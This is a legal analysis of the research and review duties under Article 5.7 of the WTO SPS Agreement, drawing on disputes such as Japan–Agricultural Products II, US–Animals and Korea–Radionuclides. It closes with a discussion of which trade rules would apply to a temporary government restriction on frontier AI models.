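### What paragraph 92 requires

Japan said it was already seeking the missing information. It received new data whenever an exporter applied for approval of another variety, and its research station continued to study the treatments. It also argued that a duty to "seek" information does not require results. The EC agreed with Japan that the panel was wrong to demand specific information, because Article 5.7 sets out no procedure for collecting it.

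The Appellate Body accepted part of this argument. In paragraph 92 of its report, it noted that the treaty sets no "explicit prerequisites" for the information, prescribes no way of collecting it, and does not specify what results a government must achieve. A government may therefore commission a trial, search the literature or ask exporters for data.

Under the treaty, the information must serve a more objective risk assessment, and the Appellate Body held that it must be "germane" to that assessment. For a pest, the assessment evaluates the risk "according to the SPS measures which might be applied", so the assessor must consider how a control would change the risk. More research on the codling moth's life cycle would not have shown whether testing each variety made Japan's orchards safer.

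The exporters had tested whether a treatment killed moths on a particular variety, as the guidelines required. No study had examined whether "varietal characteristics cause a divergency in quarantine efficacy", meaning whether the variety itself changes how well the treatment works. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that Japan had not sought the information it needed. Japan's 1996 risk assessment of the codling moth did not mention the testing of varieties at all.

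Japan could have made a better argument from the exporters' data. The treatment's success on thirty varieties is some evidence about varieties in general, and the panel agreed that experience is a legitimate way to gather information. But when the United States pointed to those successes, Japan replied that they proved only that the treatment worked on the varieties tested. On that view, no number of further successes could show that the rule was unnecessary, so Japan could hardly claim to be learning from them.

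### A trial that would have answered the question

The experts suggested a simple first test in which researchers would put fruit in a chamber without insects, add the gas, and measure how much remained in the air. Dr Ducom said that this would take two hours, give an immediate result, and be easier than the tests Japan already required. The panel relied on such evidence when it found that Japan could have done the research relatively easily.

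The trial would have to separate the effect of variety from everything else. Researchers could, for example, pick six varieties of nectarine at the same ripeness from the same three orchards, over two seasons. They would store all the fruit for the same time and fumigate equal weights of each variety in the same chamber at the same temperature. They would repeat each test several times and compare the CxT values.

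Researchers would also need to know how much the gas readings vary within a single variety. Mr Taylor cited a study of walnuts in which the fatty acids differed more from year to year within one variety than between varieties in the same year. If gas readings for nectarines showed the same pattern, Japan would have little reason to regulate by variety. If one variety consistently absorbed much more gas, the researchers could fumigate infested fruit of that variety at the approved dose and check whether any pests survived. If any did, Japan would have a reason to require a different treatment for that variety.

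Dr Heather was less optimistic. He thought that fully explaining the relationship between variety and treatment would probably be beyond the resources of both governments in the time available. This does not excuse Japan, because Article 5.7 requires a government to seek information for a *more* objective assessment, which can be far from complete, and even the short trial would have added to what Japan knew.

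The panel also found that Japan could have replaced its existing rule with a sorption test, which would have restricted trade less. Japan appealed on the ground that the United States had never argued for this alternative, and the Appellate Body reversed the finding. The reversal concerned Article 5.6 and did not affect the ruling on research under Article 5.7.

### Best efforts from the day of adoption

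In *US–Continued Suspension* (2008, para. 679), the Appellate Body said that a government must make "best efforts" to fill the gaps in the evidence from the day it adopts the measure. It can do new research or gather information from international organisations and other sources. It should be able to identify the gaps and the steps it intends to take to fill them. It does not have to guarantee specific results or predict what the research will find.

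The panel that reviewed the EC's hormone ban considered only condition one, so neither it nor the Appellate Body decided whether the EC's 17 studies would have met condition three. The word "should" leaves it unclear whether the lack of a plan is itself a breach or only evidence that the government is not trying to obtain the information. A ministry would be unwise to rely on this difference, because if it cannot name the gaps in the evidence, it will also struggle to show under condition one that the evidence is insufficient.

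For grey ring, the invented lemon disease, the ministry could write that nobody knows whether spores survive three weeks in a refrigerated ship, and then name the laboratory that will test this, the start date and the budget. If it promised only "further research into grey ring", it would not be saying what information is missing or how the ministry will obtain it.

In an emergency, a panel will judge the government's steps in light of the urgency. A ministry that has to stop a shipment overnight could probably begin with a one-page plan and add the details once it has found a suitable laboratory. The Appellate Body did not suggest that an emergency removes the duty to seek the missing information.

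The same paragraph describes insufficiency as "not a perennial state, but rather a transitory one", which lasts only until the government obtains the evidence for a more objective assessment. If the evidence could remain insufficient indefinitely, the government could use a provisional measure to restrict trade forever without assessing the risk. The description makes sense as a limit on the exemption, but it is too optimistic as a prediction about science, because some questions stay open however hard people work on them.

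### Who should pay

Article 5.7 requires the government that adopts the measure to seek the missing information, but does not specify who must pay for the research. In the codling moth dispute, exporting countries had commissioned all but two of the studies. Japan defended this by arguing that exporters know more about foreign pests and goods. Its argument is reasonable, since a country without the codling moth has good reason to avoid breeding thousands of them for experiments.

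However, exporters prove that a treatment works to gain access to a market. Finding out whether the importing country needs its own rule is a different task, and Article 5.7 makes it the importing government's responsibility. A sorption test would not have required Japan to handle any moths. A government can ask exporters to share the cost, but if nobody does the research, the government's measure is at risk.

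The Appellate Body does not specify in either report how much a poor country must spend. "Best efforts" suggests that a panel should consider what the government can afford. The Appellate Body expressly allows governments to gather existing data from international organisations, which may cost much less than a new trial.

### Whether the exporter's data count

The panel accepted that Japan could take exporters' data into account. But an exporter wants its own variety approved as cheaply as possible and has little reason to investigate whether variety matters in general. A ministry that requests only the data it needs to approve the next shipment will probably receive nothing more.

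A better request form could have solved much of this problem. Japan could have asked every applicant to record the gas readings, ripeness and storage time of each batch, and then combined the results across varieties. It could also have decided in advance how many successful tests would be enough for it to stop testing new varieties. Exporters benefit from reassuring results, so a ministry should ask for the raw data and send someone to observe the important trials, as Japan already did for its final tests.

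### When the gap cannot be closed

A government does not breach condition three if its trial is inconclusive, because the treaty does not require a particular result. The government would still need to explain what it will try next. Repeating a method that has already failed would be weak evidence of best efforts.

Some gaps may be impossible to fill. Amador Hasbun (2009), in *The Precautionary Principle in the SPS Agreement*, writes that scientists trace uncertainty to inappropriate data, ignorance or indeterminacy. Research can improve poor data and reduce ignorance. Under the 2008 ruling, a government should name a step that would help, but it may be unable to do so if an outcome is truly indeterminate.

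Such a government might still produce a qualitative risk assessment that describes what nobody can predict, and rely on Article 5.1. If it cannot, Article 5.7 offers little help, however serious the danger. The government could argue that the Appellate Body wanted all four conditions interpreted with precaution in mind, but it would have to overcome the Appellate Body's view that insufficiency is temporary. Neither report explains how a panel should choose between the two.

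### How the duty fails in practice

The panel found no evidence that Japan had sought the necessary information, so a ministry should expect to need documents proving that it did. The same documents would help an exporting country find weaknesses in a measure.

| What goes wrong | Document that would reveal it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry starts work only after another government complains. | The research plan and the first contract | Dates long after the measure began |
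| The ministry never identifies the gap. | The scientific memo supporting the measure | A broad topic, with no question that a study could answer |
| The plan exists only on paper. | The budget and staff assignments | No money, laboratory or responsible official |
| The research addresses the wrong question. | The study protocol | No test of whether the control changes the risk |
| The study cannot isolate the cause. | The methods section and raw data | Uncontrolled differences, such as apples stored for one month and for three |
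| The ministry leaves the research to exporters. | The testing guidelines or data request form | Questions only about whether to approve the exporter's own product |
| The findings never reach the people assessing the risk. | The latest draft of the risk assessment | No mention of the new studies or of the measure itself |

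## Condition four: reviewing the measure within a reasonable period

Article 5.7 sets no fixed deadline for the review. In paragraph 93 of its 1999 report on *Japan–Agricultural Products II*, the Appellate Body held that a reasonable period depends on the circumstances of each case, including the difficulty of obtaining the additional information and the characteristics of the provisional measure.

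### Four years for an easy question

Japan required exporters to repeat pest tests on every variety of fruit. It wanted the reasonable period for reviewing this rule to start in January 1995, when the SPS Agreement took effect, and to be long enough for knowledge to accumulate as more varieties passed the tests. According to the WTO report, the United States said that even if Japan's duties dated only from 1995, the rule had been in place for at least 30 years. The Appellate Body noted that the duty to review had existed only since 1 January 1995, but agreed with the panel that Japan had not reviewed its rule in time. The panel had reported in October 1998, a little under four years after the duty began.

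Four years was too long for Japan because the panel had found that it could collect the missing information fairly easily, starting with a two-hour test. The period is therefore not a general limit. Four years might be reasonable for learning whether a chemical causes slow-growing tumours, but it is far too long when a government never tries to make a simple measurement.

The EC, a third party in the dispute, disagreed. It argued that four years was not unreasonable and that the duty to seek information did not require results by any particular date. In its view, the period should depend on the risk and on the kind of measure needed to reach the government's chosen level of protection.

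Part of this argument is still valid, because the Appellate Body's two factors are only examples and a panel could also consider how serious the risk is. But the EC's point about results did not help Japan, which had not looked for the right information. The United States argued that Japan had thereby "precluded itself" from reviewing the rule, since it had no relevant information to review it against.

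The Appellate Body did not explain how a measure's characteristics affect the time allowed for review. A complete ban costs exporters more each month than an extra inspection does, which is a reason to review it sooner. The EC's approach could allow a longer period if the ban kept out a devastating disease. A ministry that wants the longer period should be able to show that the research takes that long, because the danger alone does not explain why a review takes four years.

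### Idle time in US–Animals

The *US–Animals* panel, which reported in 2015, applied a stricter reading. The United States had banned fresh beef from Argentina in 2001 after outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle and other hoofed animals. Argentina later asked the United States to readmit beef from the north of the country and to recognise Patagonia, in the south, as free of the disease. In 2012, Argentina brought a WTO dispute over the continuing restrictions and the delay in deciding its requests.

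The United States invoked Article 5.7. *U.S. First Executive Summary* (2014), a brief from the US trade representative's office (USTR), argued that when Argentina applied in 2002, nobody knew whether the country still had the disease or could control it. A later USTR brief argued that the legal question was whether the time taken to seek information and review the measure was reasonable, not how long it was. By then, the United States had a 103-page draft risk analysis for northern Argentina.

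The panel followed *EC–Biotech*, which had read "reasonable period of time" much like the ban on "undue delay" in Annex C's rules on procedures for checking and approving products. The later *Korea–Radionuclides* panel summarised this as meaning that a government must act "as quickly as legally possible", although it may have legitimate reasons for delay.

The *US–Animals* panel's findings on undue delay show what this standard can involve. For Patagonia, the WTO panel report examines separate stretches of time:

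- The panel excused a delay between March and November 2004.
- It did not excuse the 19 months between the US risk analysis for southern Patagonia, in June 2005, and the proposed rule based on it.
- It did not excuse another 19 months between the end of public comments on that rule, in March 2007, and the request for a new site visit.
- It did not excuse the nearly four years between the site visit of February 2009 and the start of the panel proceedings in January 2013.

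During those last four years, the US agency responsible for animal health did not ask Argentina for more information about the disease in Patagonia. The United States said it had needed a further visit, in November 2013, to "re-confirm and update" what it knew. The panel answered that this did not by itself justify the delay. When Argentina asked for an explanation in 2010, the agency replied that making rules thoroughly could take time, which the panel did not consider a precise explanation.

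These findings concern Annex C, but under the panel's reading of Article 5.7 they left the United States little chance of showing that it had reviewed its Patagonia restrictions within a reasonable period. USTR was right that the total time taken is not the test, but this did not help its case because the panel was looking for periods in which officials had no good reason to wait.

"As quickly as legally possible" is still a demanding reading of "reasonable". The rule on undue delay mainly concerns officials processing applications, while a review under Article 5.7 may have to wait for an experiment. The rule's allowance for delays with legitimate reasons can account for this difference. A two-year trial that could not be shortened justifies waiting two years, but not leaving the results unread for another year.

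### Korea's restrictions after Fukushima

*Korea–Radionuclides* produced the fullest discussion of a review that a government began and did not finish. On 11 March 2011, an accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear power plant released radioactive material into the air and sea. South Korea, known at the WTO as Korea, restricted Japanese food in stages. Japan challenged four sets of measures:

- In 2011, Korea required additional tests on Japanese food other than fish and livestock products.
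- In 2012, it banned Alaska pollock from one Japanese prefecture and Pacific cod from five.
- In 2013, it extended the additional tests to fish and livestock products.
- Also in 2013, it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures. Japan's challenge to this blanket ban covered 28 products.

The additional tests applied when inspectors found more than 0.5 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of radioactive caesium or iodine in a kilogram of food. The exporter then had to have the food tested for at least strontium and plutonium. Korea rejected food outright only above 100 becquerels per kilogram, so a shipment far below the safety limit could still need more tests.

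The WTO panel report *Korea* (2018) examines these measures against all four conditions. The panel first put the burden of proof on Korea. It reasoned that otherwise a government could escape several duties just by asserting that its measure was provisional, and every complainant would have to disprove this in advance. The panel quoted *US–Animals* for the basic rule that whoever asserts something must prove it. That rule is hard to reconcile with the *EC–Biotech* panel's view that the complainant bears the burden under Article 5.7. Adopted panel reports bind only the parties to the dispute, so neither *US–Animals* nor *EC–Biotech* settles the question for later panels.

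The panel looked at what scientists knew when Korea adopted each measure, whereas the *Japan–Apples* panel had judged the evidence available at the time of the dispute. The panel accepted that the evidence was insufficient when Korea introduced its 2011 tests, because regulators did not yet know what the plant had released or how much. Japan had also imposed emergency limits without a risk assessment.

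The later measures failed. The 2012 bans copied Japan's own restrictions, which rested on an assessment by Japan's food safety body and on monitoring of the fish. Korea adopted the 2013 measures after the plant's operator disclosed new leaks, and argued that nobody knew how much radioactive material had escaped. The panel's experts replied that testing food is the best way to find out what is in it. Measurements of the fish could support a risk assessment even if the total released into the sea was uncertain.

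Korea also feared another accident. The panel sympathised, but pointed out that an accident could happen at any nuclear plant at any time. It regarded this as an "inherent and permanent uncertainty", which falls outside the purpose of Article 5.7. It added that Korea could impose new measures if another accident happened.

The 2011 tests and the 2012 bans met the condition of being based on available pertinent information because they closely followed Japan's measures. For the 2013 measures, Korea listed studies, data on leaks and the Codex standard for radioactive material in food. The panel held that a list was not enough, because Korea had to show how the information had served as the basis for the measures. Korea's announcement had mentioned only public concern and the difficulty of predicting how events would develop. The Codex standard did not support a blanket ban either, since it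 sets levels below which countries can safely trade food.

Korea met the condition of seeking information. It had asked Japan questions, received answers on several occasions from 2011 onwards, and regularly consulted public monitoring data.

In February 2014, Korea planned a review of 14 to 18 weeks. That September, it announced that it was starting to review the 2013 measures and that a committee of outside experts would study Japan's answers. It later told the panel that it had completed every step of the February plan except the last, preparing the final reassessment report, but it did not explain why that step was incomplete.

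Korea itself said that the committee's experts did not represent the government, received no government money and had no basis in Korean law. They stopped work in June 2015, after Japan opened the dispute. The panel concluded that their work was not part of a formal government review and that the start of a WTO dispute did not excuse a delay. Korea had not provided sufficient evidence that the government itself had conducted a review since September 2014, so all four sets of measures failed this condition.

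Under the panel's findings, Korea lost the protection of Article 5.7 for the 2011 tests only because it did not finish a review. It had met the other three conditions: the evidence was insufficient, Korea relied on pertinent information, and it kept asking for more.

The panel did not say how long the review should have taken. Korea itself had estimated 14 to 18 weeks, and the panel objected mainly to the unexplained halt. A government that publishes a timetable gives its trading partners an easy way to measure delay, but without one it would find it harder to show that it was making progress.

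### Why the findings have no legal effect

Korea appealed, arguing first that the panel should not have ruled on Article 5.7. Japan had not included the article in its request for a panel. Korea had relied on it only to help interpret other provisions and to argue that gaps in the evidence mattered to Japan's claims of discrimination and unnecessary restriction. Korea had told the panel before the hearings ended that a ruling on Article 5.7 would be outside the panel's mandate.

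The Appellate Body agreed, explaining in the WTO's *Korea* (2019) that when a government cites a provision only as context, a panel may use it to interpret other rules but may not decide whether the measure complies with it. Korea had never claimed that Article 5.7 exempted its measures from the duties Japan invoked, so the panel had exceeded its mandate, and its findings under Article 5.7 were "moot and of no legal effect".

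The Appellate Body did not consider Korea's other objections, including those about the burden of proof, the evidence and the review, so it neither approved nor rejected the panel's reasoning on these points. A lawyer cannot cite the case as a ruling that Korea failed condition four. Later panels may still adopt parts of the reasoning they find persuasive, and the parts drawn from earlier Appellate Body reports keep the authority of those reports. These include the general test from paragraph 93, which the Appellate Body repeated in 2019.

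I would be a mistake to read the result as approval of Korea's delay.

The Appellate Body did not rule on that question and reversed the panel's findings of discrimination and unnecessary restriction for other reasons. The case shows that a government that wants the exemption in Article 5.7 must claim it as a defence and be ready to prove it. A complainant that wants a ruling on the four conditions should name the article in its panel request.

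### How an emergency changes the timing

Under the WTO Appellate Body report on *US–Continued Suspension* (2008), a panel should consider the demands of an emergency when judging both the review and the search for information. During an outbreak, a ministry's scientists may spend weeks tracing infected shipments, and a panel should not expect them to write a review at the same time.

The Appellate Body did not say how long this allowance lasts. The allowance exists because officials have more urgent work during an emergency, so it makes sense for it to shrink as the emergency passes. An emergency can also make an early review more important, because a ban imposed quickly is likely to cover too much. A short first review could release goods that turn out to be safe and leave the harder questions for later.

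Some emergency measures do not need Article 5.7. The Korea panel noted that scientists may already understand a danger well enough to assess it quickly. In its example, *US–Animals*, so much was known about foot-and-mouth disease that identifying the outbreak and its possible effects was an adequate risk assessment for a temporary ban on all imports. A government in that position can rely on Article 5.1 at first, but it will need a fuller assessment to keep the ban.

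### A review is more than a renewal

A minister can renew a measure with a signature, which extends the time it stays in force, but a review requires officials to reconsider the measure itself. Because the word "accordingly" in Article 5.7 ties the review to the research, officials have to examine what the research has found and decide what those findings mean for the restriction.

Reviewing the measure involves reopening the first two conditions. Officials should ask whether the evidence now allows a risk assessment and, if it does not, whether the information still supports restricting the goods and origins the measure covers. They should also check whether the research is answering the right question. An expiry date can force a timely decision, but a government that extends the measure without looking at the evidence has not reviewed it.

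Neither Article 5.7 nor the rulings discussed here limit how many reviews a measure can survive. Since a government need not guarantee results, an honest review may conclude that the evidence is still insufficient. However, the Appellate Body's view that insufficiency is temporary weighs against renewing a measure indefinitely. The best reading is that a measure can lawfully survive several reviews if each one considers new work and identifies a realistic next step, which becomes harder to show over time. If no conceivable result would end the measure, as with Korea's fear of a future accident, the government is dealing with permanent uncertainty.

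Suppose a ministry has suspended imports of fresh lemons because of grey ring, the invented fungal disease, and has ordered a trial to test whether its spores survive cold storage. At the first review, the trial has failed because the refrigeration broke down. The ministry keeps the suspension and repeats the trial. At the second review, the results show that spores survive on one thick-skinned variety but die on the others. The ministry readmits the other varieties and begins testing whether discarded peel can infect a tree. At the third review, scientists have enough data to rate the likelihood of an outbreak. The ministry must now complete a risk assessment and either base a measure on it or lift the suspension.

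If the ministry had instead issued three one-year extensions, each stating that the situation remained uncertain, it would have restricted trade for just as long without reviewing the measure.

### China's ban on Japanese seafood

China's restrictions on Japanese seafood show how hard it can be to tell a scientific review from a political decision. China, which had bought more than a fifth of Japan's seafood exports, banned all Japanese seafood in August 2023, when Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant into the Pacific.

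In June 2025, China announced that it would reopen its market to Japanese seafood, except from ten prefectures whose seafood it had already restricted before the release. The Asia Business Daily's *China Imposes Additional Retaliation, Halts Japanese Seafood Imports* dates the first shipment, six tons of frozen scallops from Hokkaido, to 5 November. Two weeks later, China stopped imports again.

Reports gave more than one reason for the suspension. According to The Jakarta Post's *China to suspend imports of Japanese seafood amid diplomatic dispute* (2025), China told Japan that it needed to monitor the water release further. Sources in Jiji Press' *China to Suspend Japanese Fishery Imports Again* (2025) said that China would stop accepting applications to re-register Japanese export facilities because screening them would take too long. The halt also followed remarks by Japan's prime minister,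 Sanae Takaichi, that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could trigger a Japanese military response. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2025), neither confirmed nor denied the suspension when asked about it on 20 November, and urged Japan to correct Takaichi's "erroneous" remarks. In March 2026, Jiji Press' *15 Years On* (2026) described the restrictions as a diplomatic card.

If China defended the restrictions under Article 5.7, the partial reopening would be its best evidence of a review. The reopening came about 22 months after the ban and narrowed the ban by region, as one would expect if monitoring data had reassured officials about most of Japan. The renewed halt would be much harder to defend. A need for more monitoring could justify caution, but China would need to show what had changed in two weeks or what question the monitoring was meant to answer. A decision based on a prime minister's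 remarks about Taiwan would not be a review carried out "accordingly", because those remarks have no bearing on radioactivity in scallops.

### Time and difficulty compared

The table compares four disputes. Except in the hormones case, the times run to the panel's report or to the start of the panel proceedings.

| Dispute | Measure | Time elapsed | Difficulty of the research | Outcome on timing |
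|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Japan–Agricultural Products II* | Separate pest tests for each variety of fruit | Just under four years from January 1995 | Relatively easy; a first test would take two hours | Japan failed condition four. |
| *US–Continued Suspension* | Provisional ban on meat from cattle treated with five hormones | About five years from adoption to the appeal ruling | Hard; cancer develops slowly and has many causes | No ruling on the review |
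| *US–Animals* | Restrictions on animals and meat from Patagonia | Nearly four years after the 2009 site visit | Little left to do; the agency already had enough information | The panel found undue delay under Annex C. |
| *Korea–Radionuclides* | Tests and bans on Japanese food | About four and a half years for the 2011 tests; about two for the 2013 measures | Manageable; laboratories could test the food directly | The panel found no timely review, but the finding has no legal effect. |

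## Which trade rules would apply to a restriction on frontier AI

The SPS Agreement does not cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A temporary legal restriction on training, releasing or using such models therefore does not have to meet the four conditions of Article 5.7, and a government cannot invoke Article 5.7 to defend it. Other WTO rules may apply, depending on what the government restricts. The four conditions can still guide the design of a restriction, but only by analogy.

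### Why an AI restriction is not an SPS measure

Annex A limits SPS measures to those aimed at pests, diseases and unsafe food or feed. An AI model is software and fits none of these categories.

The *EC–Biotech* panel read the list broadly when it applied the SPS Agreement to genetically modified crops. It accepted, for example, that a modified plant could count as a pest if it grew where people did not want it. Peel (2006), in *Might Be an SPS Risk!*, considered the findings on scope perhaps the most extraordinary in the panel's report, because they extended the agreement to health and environmental risks that relate only indirectly to the arrival of pests.

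Even on that reading, the harm begins with a living plant that can enter a country and spread. A model can also spread, in that people can copy it, but a computer virus is a disease only metaphorically.

A government might try to get around this by pointing to misuse, such as the risk that a model could help someone design a virus that kills cattle. Annex A covers measures that protect animals from risks "arising from" the spread of disease-causing organisms, and a panel has accepted indirect links for crops, so the government could ask for this one to be accepted too. The argument is weak because the model carries no organism, and someone would still have to make the virus and release it. It is weaker still for human diseases, which Annex A covers only if they come from pests or are carried by animals, plants or their products.

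Even if the argument succeeded, it would cover very little. The *EC–Biotech* panel held that a measure can have both SPS and other purposes, and that the other purposes fall under other agreements. A restriction meant to prevent both cattle disease and cyberattacks would still need a defence under another agreement for the part about cyberattacks. According to a summary of the ruling by InforMEA, a UN information portal on environmental treaties, the EC's moratorium on crop approvals fell outside the SPS Agreement because the EC had not applied it to achieve its level of sanitary or phytosanitary protection. A connection to a listed risk therefore does not bring a measure under the Agreement if the measure itself does something else.

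Article 1.4 of the SPS Agreement preserves governments' rights under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) for measures that the SPS Agreement does not cover, so the TBT Agreement is the natural one to consider next.

### Product, service or neither

Suppose a government adopts a one-year restriction on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Nobody may train such a model in the country, sell a device that runs one, or offer online access to one.

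The training limit may not restrict trade at all, because it applies to data centres within the country and does not stop any product or service at the border. It could still affect trade if the country sells computing time to foreign developers, or if it has promised foreign companies the right to set up and run computing businesses there. But a government that limits only domestic training, and treats foreign-owned and local developers alike, faces little legal risk under WTO rules.

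The ban on devices concerns goods, while the ban on online access looks more like a restriction on a service, although the two are hard to distinguish when a customer can either download a model or use it remotely. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, treats the classification as unresolved, argues that a general "goods" label is legally untenable, and analyses national AI rules mainly as restrictions on services. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, argues more broadly that the EU's AI Act is difficult to evaluate under WTO agreements because their rules do not suit the technology.

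The agreements have different requirements, so a government that is unsure which one covers its restriction should check the restriction against both.

### If the restriction concerns a product

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) covers technical regulations. In two disputes, over asbestos and sardines, the Appellate Body used a three-part test to identify them. A rule must apply to an identifiable product or group of products, lay down their characteristics, and be mandatory.

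A rule that no household robot may run a model above the threshold would probably meet this test, but a flat ban on releasing the models might not. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body suggested that a simple ban on raw asbestos fibres might not be a technical regulation, because it would not set any characteristics for a product. A threshold based on training computing power raises a further difficulty, because it describes how a developer made the model. In a later dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body required a production method to have a sufficient connection to the characteristics of the product. A government could argue that this connection exists, because more computing power generally makes a model more capable. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) lists whether AI fits the TBT framework at all among the unresolved challenges.

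Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". The listed objectives include national security and human health or safety. A panel considers the risks of not achieving the objective, and may look at "available scientific and technical information", among other things, to assess them. The article does not require a risk assessment or set a minimum amount of evidence. The complaining government must show that the rule is too restrictive, usually by pointing to a less restrictive alternative that would work as well.

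Article 2.3 of the TBT Agreement comes closest to the duty of review in Article 5.7. A government may not keep a technical regulation if the circumstances or objectives behind it no longer exist, or if they have changed so that a less trade-restrictive rule would be enough. But the government does not have to schedule a review or look for evidence of change, so it could wait until another government complained.

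Under Article 2.10, a government facing an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security may skip the usual advance notice, as under Annex B of the SPS Agreement. When it adopts the rule, it must immediately notify other members and explain the urgent problem, and it must take their comments into account. The article sets no expiry date for such a rule and does not require any research afterwards.

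### If the restriction concerns access to a service

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a government's duties on market access and equal treatment with local suppliers apply only in the sectors it has listed as open to foreign suppliers. A government that has opened computer services without conditions would have difficulty defending a ban on online access to a foreign model.

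In *US–Gambling* (2005), Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its companies from offering online betting to customers in the United States. The laws mentioned no number, but the Appellate Body held that a complete ban on remote supply in a sector the United States had opened amounted to a quota of zero, which the market access rules forbid. A ban on online access to frontier models could violate these rules for the same reason, even if it treated domestic and foreign developers alike.

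The government would then need an exception. Article XIV of GATS permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, or to maintain public order against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The defending government must prove that its measure is necessary. A panel weighs the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to that goal and how much it restricts trade, then compares the measure with reasonably available alternatives. A separate article covers essential security interests.

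*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines the AI Act under both GATS and the TBT Agreement, including how its bans on certain systems, such as those for social scoring, may conflict with trade rules. Those bans target particular uses of AI, whereas a limit on every model above a threshold would also block many harmless uses. Such a limit would be harder to justify as necessary if a narrower rule could prevent the harm.

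### The general exceptions for goods

GATT also applies to restrictions on trade in goods, whether or not they are technical regulations. In *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Shang and Du studied trade sanctions against countries that use AI for surveillance or to threaten other countries' security. They found that such sanctions might breach several basic duties under GATT and GATS, including those against discrimination and quotas, so the main question would be whether the sanctions could be justified. The same is true of a safety restriction that stops imports. A rule that applies equally to domestic and foreign products is more likely to avoid the discrimination claims. Argentina lost a discrimination claim in *EC–Biotech* because it had not shown that the alleged worse treatment of its crops was due to their foreign origin.

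Article XX(b) of GATT permits measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, provided the government does not use them for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or as disguised protectionism. The government has to prove that a health risk exists and that the measure is necessary. In the asbestos dispute, the Appellate Body held that a government does not have to quantify the risk and may rely in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. Unlike Article 5.7, Article XX(b) has no provision for cases where the evidence is too weak to assess the risk at all.

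Article XXI lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in listed circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel held that it could check whether such an emergency existed and whether the measure had a plausible connection to it. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself. When panels rejected its security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case, so the rulings never became binding. According to World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO*, the United States was still relying on Article XXI for tariffs in 2026, and India replied that they looked like ordinary safeguards for industry.

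A government that wants to restrict AI quickly may prefer to rely on Article XXI because it requires little evidence. But fear that a domestic company will release a dangerous model is not clearly an emergency in *international relations*. The defence would be stronger if the government were responding to a hostile state's use of AI.

| Rule | Evidence a government needs | Duty to seek more information | Duty to review |
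|---|---|---|---|
| TBT Articles 2.2 and 2.3 | No fixed minimum; scientific and technical information is relevant | None | Partial: it may not keep a rule that changed circumstances have made unnecessary |
| TBT Article 2.10 | An urgent problem, explained to other members | None | None, beyond considering their comments |
| GATS Article XIV | Proof that the measure is necessary | None | None |
| GATT Article XX(b) | Proof of a health risk and of necessity | None | None |
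| GATT Article XXI | A listed security circumstance and a plausible connection to it | None | None |
| SPS Article 5.7 (not applicable to AI) | Some evidence of a risk, but too little to assess it | Yes | Yes, within a reasonable period |

Of the rules in the table, only Article 5.7 obliges a government to seek new evidence about the danger. A government that never reviews its restriction still runs a risk under the GATT and GATS exceptions, because new evidence that the danger was small would make it harder to prove the restriction necessary.

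### How WTO members have treated AI rules so far

Governments have discussed AI rules mostly in the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement. The EU notified its draft AI Act there in November 2021 and listed consumer protection and human health or safety among the Act's objectives. Notifying a rule does not prove that the agreement applies to it, because a government can notify a rule as a precaution.

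In March 2022, China raised a specific trade concern about the draft, a step that let it question the rule without starting a dispute. China considered the definition of an AI system too broad and wanted the EU to drop market inspectors' power to demand source code. The EU answered that its definition built on the OECD's and that inspectors would have to give reasons before seeing a high-risk system's code. From November 2022, China also questioned the procedures for checking compliance and the size of the penalties. These were arguments about cost and confidentiality. Nobody asked whether the evidence of danger was good enough, which would have been the first question under the SPS Agreement.

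By one estimate, WTO members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products by June 2025 and raised concerns about 50 of them. The count is rough because it came from a keyword search sorted by hand, and it includes drones, 5G equipment and medical software as well as AI. Concerns rarely become disputes. By November 2024, members had made 56,314 notifications under the TBT Agreement across all products and raised 846 concerns, but there had been only 11 disputes. The TBT Committee's minutes contain little detailed discussion of technical solutions for AI, and governments often settle their concerns in private.

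The committee has continued to discuss the subject. In October 2025 it was preparing sessions on critical and emerging technologies for November, according to the WTO notice *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025).

According to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that reports on trade talks, China made similar arguments in the WTO's services council in 2026, when it criticised EU cybersecurity rules that single out "high-risk suppliers". That complaint did not concern AI, but a restriction on frontier models from particular countries would invite the same one.

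Regional and bilateral treaties add little. When Azevedo surveyed them in 2024, only five trade agreements had provisions specifically on AI, and most of these encouraged cooperation on trustworthy AI.

### Niu's proposal to use Article 5.7 elsewhere

No trade rule that could apply to AI requires research, and only one comes close to requiring review, so a government that wants those duties would have to write them into its own law. Niu (2007), in *Can Article 5.7 of the WTO SPS Agreement be a Model*, made a similar proposal for environmental and health policy in general. Many treaties mention precaution, but none sets out legal conditions for using it, so Niu suggested that governments outside the WTO's jurisdiction adopt the four conditions. The paper does not discuss AI.

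Niu compared the four conditions with other attempts to turn precaution into a procedure, including one scholar's list of ten elements, another's eight-element model, and a ten-step guide from Scotland's nature conservation agency. Niu found these too idealistic, too complicated or too limited in use. By contrast, about 150 WTO members had already accepted Article 5.7 and had a decade of experience with it. Niu also thought other countries would more readily recognise a measure that met the four conditions.

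In Niu's version, the first two conditions determine when a government may act, and the other two keep the measure temporary. After a review, the government replaces the measure with a permanent one if research has confirmed the danger, or ends it if research has shown that the original fear was mistaken. If research has produced nothing new, the measure stays in force while the government waits for better evidence.

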